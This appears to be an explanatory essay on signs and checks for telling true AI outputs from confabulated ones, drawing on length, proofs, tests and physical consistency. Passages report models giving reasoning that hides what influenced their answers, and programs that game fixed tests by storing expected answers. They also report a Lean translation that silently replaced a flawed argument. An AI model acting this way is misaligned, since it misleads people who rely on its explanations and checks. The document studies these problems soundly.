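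The pattern also appears in newer models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that wrong responses were longer than right ones in nearly all the reasoning models it examined. This was true even for responses well below the maximum length, so running out of room can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026 when they compared each model's wrong answers with its own right ones.

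One possible reason is that difficult questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. If so, length partly reflects the difficulty of the question, and would be less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question. Length is also useless when the reader sets it, because someone who asks for a 500-word biography will get about 500 words whether the model has learned much about the person or nothing.

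A long explanation can be a sign of confabulation, but readers tend to take it as a reason to trust the answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer.

### Repetition and other visible faults

Wang and colleagues also had their judge look for unnecessary repetition, leftover draft reasoning and arguments that don't support their conclusion. These faults were more common in wrong answers than in right ones of similar length. Among the longest sixth of responses written after a reasoning stage, about 52% of the wrong ones and 22% of the right ones had at least one fault, counting contradictions. Without a reasoning stage, the figures were 86% and 56%.

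These percentages combine results from many models. Weak models make more mistakes and also write worse, so part of the difference between right and wrong answers comes from differences between models. Within individual models, wrong answers generally differed from right ones in the same direction, but we can't tell from the combined figures how large the difference is for any particular model.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested how training changes these signs. They trained two small models in two ways. One rewarded only right answers, and the other also subtracted a small penalty for visible faults.

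| Model and reward | Right answers | Any fault | Repetition | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, right answers only | 48.1% | 51.6% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, with penalty | 47.3% | 38.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, right answers only | 50.6% | 44.3% | 36.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with penalty | 50.7% | 30.0% | 15.2% | 10.9% |

The penalty more than halved the rate of repetition but did not noticeably change the answers' accuracy. Someone who had learned to distrust repetitive answers would therefore see far fewer warnings of the model's errors.

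The results don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show whether the remaining repetition is a better or worse sign of error than before. It could well be better, since wrong answers already earned nothing, so the penalty affected only the right ones. Contradictions became slightly rarer in one model and slightly more common in the other. They carried a smaller penalty than repetition, and automatic judges find them harder to recognise.

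### Where errors fall in a long answer

Errors can be more common towards the end of a long text. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries of long documents became less faithful towards the end, for instance in summaries of 800 words. Chakrabarti found a similar rise in unsupported claims in answers from small Qwen models. So someone who has time to check only a few claims may do well to choose some from the end.

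But the number of words may not itself matter. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports two experiments on models that describe images. In one, the researchers cropped each picture to about a third of its area. In the other, they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked the model for further details. Both changes made errors appear earlier in the response.

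Both changes also left the model with less to describe. A plausible explanation is that errors become common once a model runs out of things it has good grounds to say. That may happen late in a long summary, early in a description of a cropped photograph, or in the first sentence about an obscure subject. So the beginning of an answer can also be wrong, even though errors often cluster at the end.

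Early errors can also cause later ones. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports an experiment on rarely documented subjects in which researchers replaced the first error in an answer and let the model continue. This halved the number of errors that followed, even when the replacement was also false. To use this, a reader would have to find the first error, which usually means checking the claims one by one.

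In the stories that Li and colleagues studied, contradictions were most common around the middle. This pattern isn't comparable with the results for false claims, because a contradiction needs an earlier passage to contradict, and the checker always treated the later passage as the mistake.

### Wording and risky questions

Many people would rightly be suspicious of an exact birth date for a little-known engineer. Their suspicion comes from what they know about the subject, since the sentence may have the same wording as one about Isambard Kingdom Brunel, whose birth date appears in thousands of texts.

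We can separate evidence in the text from evidence that depends on knowing the subject by replacing every name, date and figure in an answer with a code letter, using the same letter each time an item appears. Someone reading the coded version could still notice its length, its hedges and many of its contradictions. But they couldn't tell whether it was about Brunel or an obscure engineer, so they would have no reason to be more suspicious if it was about the obscure one.

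A reader's starting confidence in an answer depends on knowing how risky the question is, and signs in the wording then adjust that confidence. Suppose a reader starts out 95% confident in Brunel's year of birth and 40% confident in an obscure engineer's. If both answers are short, the likelihood ratio of 1.7 raises these figures to 97% and 53%, so the subject makes much more difference than the wording.

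The date's precision, like other detail, adds no further evidence that the claim is true. It makes a mistake more likely, because the model could get the decade right and the year wrong.

Exact quotations are probably risky for a similar reason. A famous remark appears word for word in many texts, so a model can learn to reproduce it. A sentence from an obscure engineer's letter appears in one text at most, but the model can just as easily invent a plausible sentence and put it in quotation marks.

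Kalai and colleagues' theorem about facts that appear once gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts. *From Architecture to Output* adds experimental support, since the models it tested rarely gave correct answers to questions about rarely documented subjects. Neither measures how often exact figures or quotations about such subjects are false, so a reader can't turn this warning into a precise probability.

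The rarity of a subject should still hold up better as a sign of confabulation than wording does when models and training change, because training a model to write differently doesn't supply missing facts. A larger model or a search tool would make more subjects safe to ask about. Training a model to decline when it is unsure could also weaken the sign, since the model would more often be right on the obscure questions it still answered.

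Readers can misjudge rarity too. A chemical reaction few people have heard of may appear in hundreds of textbooks, while the early life of a well-known local politician may appear in none. Rarity also can't help a reader choose between two answers about the same obscure person.

### Learning from true statements alone

To test whether any of these signs works, we need false answers as well as true ones. If we had only true answers, we might learn that 90% of them are short, but not whether false answers are short just as often. We would then have only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

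In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a result about a similar limitation in an idealised setting adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work on generating correct strings. The setting has a list of candidate languages, each of which can be thought of as the set of true statements in one possible world. One of these languages, K, is the set of statements that are actually true. G is the set of statements that the model can produce.

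A detector receives statements from K one at a time, and every statement in K eventually appears. The detector can also check whether any statement is in G. After each statement it receives, it guesses whether G lies within K, which would mean that the model never produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists if and only if some algorithm can identify K, that is, eventually settle on the right language from the same examples. Very few collections of languages allow identification, and Dana Angluin worked out exactly which ones in 1980.

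The proof has two directions. If we have an algorithm that identifies K, we can search the possible statements in order for one that is in G but not in the identified language. Once the algorithm has settled on K, any such statement is an error by the model.

For the other direction, suppose we have a detector and want to identify K. We can rule out a candidate language that lacks a true statement once that statement appears among the examples. True examples can't rule out a candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones, so we give it to the detector as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually reports that it contains false statements. In the long run, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is K.

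A simple case shows why true examples may not be enough. Suppose statements are whole numbers, and the true ones are either all the numbers or only those up to some limit. A model that can produce every number makes false statements only if there is a limit.

Someone can defeat the detector by showing it 1, 2, 3 and so on until it guesses that the model makes no errors, which it must eventually do because there may be no limit. They then repeat the numbers already shown until the detector changes its guess, which it must also do because the largest number so far may be the limit. They then show it larger numbers until it changes back, and keep alternating forever. Every number eventually appears, so the model makes no errors, but the detector never settles on that answer.

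(Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which the languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. That example doesn't work, because the smallest number shown will eventually identify the language. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem.)

Labelled false examples remove the difficulty. Suppose the detector eventually sees every possible statement, true and false, with the correct label. It can then guess that the model makes no errors until it sees a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce. If there is a limit of 1,000 in the example above, the detector will eventually see 1,001 labelled "false" and change its guess. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable collection of languages.

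### What the theorem leaves open

The detector in the theorem only has to determine whether a model makes any false statements, and we already know that every current language model does. It doesn't have to identify which answers are false, which is what a reader wants to know.

The impossibility result also applies only to detectors that must eventually be right for every language in the collection, whatever order the examples come in. It doesn't rule out a detector with an AUROC of 0.8, which is often wrong but still useful.

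Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications strengthen the negative result. The theoretical detector has unlimited computing power and perfectly accurate examples, and it doesn't have to deal with prompts, so detection should be even harder in practice. This argument is reasonable for those simplifications, but practical detectors can also use information the theoretical one lacks, such as the model's probabilities, its internal activity and documents about the subject.

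The positive result is also weaker than it sounds. In the proof, the detector receives an endless list of labelled statements and finds an error only when a false statement that the model can produce appears on the list. The proof doesn't show that a detector could learn from a limited number of labelled examples to recognise false statements that nobody has labelled. That would require the labelled errors to have something in common with the new ones, which the theorem doesn't address.

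Karbasi and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why human feedback has been so useful in training language models. The result shows why examples of errors can be valuable, but it assumes that every label is correct, and human raters miss many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need and whether it could cope with wrong labels. They also propose studying the easier task of detecting only whether a model's error rate exceeds a threshold. Panigrahi and colleagues have since studied error rates in this setting, but for algorithms that generate statements, not ones that check them.

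## Answers that can be checked on their face

If someone asks a language model to factorise 8,051, it may answer 83 × 97. This is correct even if the model guessed it, and the reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. Multiplying 83 by 100 gives 8,300, and subtracting 3 × 83, or 249, leaves 8,051.

The self-vouching argument works here. Its difficult premise is that no plausible malfunction would produce the pattern. That premise depended on how specific the pattern was in the case of Jupiter's moons, but arithmetic guarantees it for the factors. No fault in the model, known or unknown, can produce a wrong factorisation that multiplies out correctly. If the reader multiplies correctly, the probability that a false answer passes is zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite.

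The model might instead have written this:

> 8,051 is a prime number. It is odd, and its digits add up to 14, so 3 does not divide it. None of 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 or 19 divides it either.

Every reason in this answer is true, but the conclusion is false. If we change the number to 8,053 and the digit sum to 16, the whole answer becomes true. To tell the two versions apart, a reader has to try dividing by the 24 primes below 90, since any composite number this small has a prime factor in that range. For 8,051, the first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the next one, 83, divides it exactly.

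Even a claim that a number is prime can be made checkable. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate, a list of numbers that a reader can use to confirm by routine arithmetic that the number is prime. A reader who doubts the answer about 8,053 could ask for a certificate instead of more reasons.

Selection and training don't weaken this kind of check, because a model can't pass it without the right answer, whereas it can adopt an assured tone without having the fact. If someone asked for factors a thousand times, threw away 999 wrong answers and kept the one that multiplied out correctly, that answer would still be right. If developers rewarded a model for giving factors with the correct product, the model would only get better at factorising.

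### What a proof checker checks

Formal proofs extend this kind of checking to much of mathematics. In a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails, however well it reads. A Lean proof can still contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing part, or axioms that its author added, so anyone relying on it should first check for both.

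Barring a bug in the checker, an accepted proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't establish that the formal statement says what people meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, gives an example from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The first version of his problem 728 asked whether, for all positive ε and C, there are positive whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that

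a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!  and  a + b > n + C · log n

For any ε below 1, we can let a and b both equal n. Both products are then n! × n!, so one divides the other, and 2n is greater than n + C · log n once n is large enough. Lean would accept this as a proof for those values of ε, although it is too trivial to count as a solution to a research problem. The source had left out an upper limit on a + b and the condition that ε be small, and the corrected version includes both.

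An AI system called Aristotle later produced a Lean proof for this problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own, with no earlier solution found in the literature. The paper also reports that the posted problem was vague and that Erdős's intended meaning was unclear. A proof checker can't determine what a problem is meant to ask, so people had to decide that.

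There can also be a gap between the formal proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate an incorrect proof into Lean. The theorem was that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were non-negative. Putting x = 0 exposes the mistake, because p(0) is 1 and the factorisation gives −1. The right factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used those in its Lean version, and Lean accepted it. A reader who saw the written proof next to the accepted one might think that Lean had confirmed the written argument, when in fact the model had replaced it.

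A model that translates a proof into Lean revises its code until the checker accepts it. The checker tests only whether the code proves the theorem, so it also accepts code that repairs a flawed argument in the original proof or replaces a sound one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much bigger case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time, and published it as a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker and doesn't confirm the lemma.

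They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper's argument or reuse its lemmas still have to check the paper themselves.

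Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about the worst case, and for a particular theorem an expert can often compare the formal statement with the intended one. The formal statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

### Proofs that only experts can check

Most mathematical proofs are still written in ordinary language, where nothing automatically rejects a bad step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false assertion can make a proof worthless even if every later step follows correctly from the one before. The writing may show no sign of the error.

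In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Ernest Davis, who had read the proofs and wrote that those from DeepMind's model and every earlier language model, "whether correct or incorrect, are written in a smooth, elegant style". OpenAI's proofs read more like an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker. Yet OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42, so its rough style was not a sign of bad mathematics.

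First Proof tests models on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at all ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company initially thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but concluded from the organisers' commentary and other experts' analysis that it was wrong. It still believed at least five of its other proofs had a high chance of being right.

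The organisers of the second round had two or three specialists referee each proof without knowing which system had written it. Harvard FAS lists the four grades as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, and rejected. Four systems produced 39 proofs. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system got one of the top two grades, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). No single system necessarily did that well, because the seven combine the best results of all four. (Nine of the survey's authors worked on one of the systems.)

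A flawed proof can be correct in most of its steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic checkers from 16 proofs, after excluding one system whose proofs contained many errors. Thirteen of the 16 were flawed, with 24 identified errors among them, an average of fewer than two each. A reader who spot-checked a few steps could easily have missed them.

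Thirty experts graded the third round, which First Proof released in October 2026, and scored correctness separately from exposition. Wrong proofs could get negative marks, while blank answers and those presented as partial got zero for correctness. The table shows the number of problems on which each system averaged at least 0.5 out of 1 for correctness, a standard that allows small, easily corrected mistakes.

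| System | Problems passed, out of ten |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

ProofCouncil passed nine problems but got full marks for exposition on only four of its proofs. So at least five of its acceptable proofs had flaws in their exposition, and a reader who trusted only proofs with full marks for exposition would have rejected more acceptable proofs than they kept. These totals don't show how well the wrong proofs were written, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for good exposition.

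Siege's score of three out of ten understates how well it did. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to submit proofs for five of the problems, so it passed three of the five it attempted. Declining warned readers in a way that submitting a wrong proof would not have.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

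The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

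Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because mathematicians have not yet worked through most of the manuscripts. In late November, Infobae reported that other papers had received corrections for faults that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean version.

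We can't tell which results to worry about from the quality of the writing, because a badly written manuscript may contain a correct proof and a well-written one may contain a sign error. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This matters much more for the results without a Lean version. A Lean proof that the checker accepts is valid however many failed attempts OpenAI discarded. For the rest, a reader depends on how well OpenAI separated good proofs from bad ones. Suppose the model wrote correct proofs for 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrong ones for the others, and the screening let through all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones. OpenAI would then have published 350 correct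 proofs and 73 wrong ones, or about one wrong proof in six. These figures are made up, but they show that even strict screening can leave many errors when most attempts fail.

Sometimes outsiders have nothing to check. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

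### The reasons a model gives

A model that factorises 8,051 correctly might explain that it noticed the number is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97. The method is valid, but 8,051 is also a stock example in descriptions of factoring methods, so the model may have learned the answer from one of those. The explanation is a good reason to accept the factors, whether or not it describes how the model found them.

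Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same problem. Developers commonly train them by rewarding correct final answers. This encourages reasoning that leads to correct answers, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning matches the calculations inside the network. The model can therefore write reasons that fit its answer even when something else influenced that answer.

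Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They then looked at the cases where the hint had changed a model's answer to the suggested one. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the suggested answer with no mention of the hint.

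Both models are now old, and the hints were artificial. A model can also answer many multiple-choice questions without writing out the steps. A long calculation may depend more on what the model writes down, which would make this kind of mismatch less likely.

How much the mismatch matters depends on whether the reader can check the reasons. A valid proof is valid even if the model reached the theorem by another route. But suppose a model recommends one of two job applicants because of the order in which their CVs appeared, and gives other, sensible reasons for its choice. Those reasons may all be true, so checking them would not reveal the effect of the order. The reader could detect it by swapping the CVs and asking again, because the model would then recommend the other applicant.

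### Programs and their tests

Running a program on cases with known answers can also reveal errors in code that looks correct. Passing a test rules out only the mistakes that would have made the program fail it.

Someone might ask a model for a program that identifies leap years and get one that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The program is neat and readable, but it gets 1900 and 2100 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester could try all 199 of them without finding the error.

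Choosing test years at random doesn't help much. The program is wrong in three years out of every 400, so ten random tests would expose it only about 7% of the time (1 − 0.9925¹⁰). Passing all ten is therefore weak evidence that the program is free of this mistake, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1. A single test on the year 1900 would show whether the program makes the mistake, but the tester would have to know about the exception to think of trying that year. This fits Mayo's rule that a passed test rules out an error only if the test would very probably have detected it.

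The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so testing a leap-year program on 400 consecutive years would cover every case, provided the expected answers were right. Few programs are this easy to test completely. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

Tests are weaker evidence when the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests. A model that leaves the exception for century years out of a leap-year program may also write a test that counts 1900 as a leap year. The program will then pass because the test contains the same mistake.

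Training can also make tests a less reliable check. If developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a fixed set of tests, a program that only stores the expected answers gets the same reward as one that works them out. Tests the model has not seen are harder to pass this way. Factorisation doesn't have this problem, because multiplying the factors checks the whole claim.

### A weather map that breaks the laws of physics

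Some checks test only whether an output is physically possible, not whether it is true. Rathkopf discusses one for SEEDS, a generative model for weather forecasting. Weather is chaotic, so forecasters usually calculate many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, which takes a lot of computing. SEEDS takes a few conventional forecasts and uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, to generate many more. Each is a complete map of the world's weather at a future date, and a typical set has 512.

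A single map represents one way the weather might turn out, so it isn't wrong merely because the weather turns out differently. It does misrepresent the weather if it shows a state of the atmosphere that physics rules out. Rathkopf's example is hydrostatic balance, in which the upward force from falling air pressure roughly cancels the weight of the air. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm layer has to be thicker to produce the same drop in pressure. For dry air, the relation is

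thickness = (R/g) · T · ln(p₁/p₂)

where R is the gas constant for dry air, g the acceleration due to gravity, T the layer's average temperature in kelvins, and p₁ and p₂ the pressures at the bottom and top. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, roughly the lower half of the atmosphere by weight, the thickness comes to about 20.3 metres per kelvin. A layer that averages 0 °C should be about 5,540 metres thick, and one that averages −20 °C about 5,130.

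Suppose a generated map combines an average temperature of −20 °C with a thickness of 5,540 metres. Either figure could appear on an ordinary winter map, but together they violate hydrostatic balance, which requires a thickness about 400 metres smaller at that temperature. Someone who judged the map by how realistic it looked would probably miss the error, while a program could find it with one multiplication.

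Passing the check is therefore better evidence than looking realistic. In a made-up example, 99% of physically possible maps pass, and faulty maps get the thickness wrong by up to 300 metres in either direction, with every error equally likely. If the check allows errors of up to 30 metres, about 10% of the faulty maps pass, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. It is much weaker evidence that a written answer doesn't contradict itself, because most false answers don't either.

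The ratio would be lower if most faulty maps had other faults. A map can satisfy hydrostatic balance and still break another physical law, just as a protein structure without overlapping atoms can still have the wrong fold. Rathkopf notes that there are too many possible inconsistencies to test for each one. The SEEDS paper reports a few checks on individual maps but mostly tests whole sets, and it acknowledges that hallucinations in single maps can't be ruled out.

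Rathkopf argues that forecasters can still rely on the set as a whole. One bad map among 512 hardly changes the estimated chance of a storm, as long as bad maps aren't too common and don't tend to go wrong in the same way. The developers also corrected the forecasts for known biases and compared the resulting probabilities with weather data they had held back. Without that comparison, 30 rainy maps out of 100 would not justify forecasting a 30% chance of rain.

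Developers could also build hydrostatic balance into a model by making it calculate every thickness from the temperature. That would remove one kind of error, but every map would then pass the check, even those with impossible winds or temperatures. Passing would therefore no longer help identify faulty maps.
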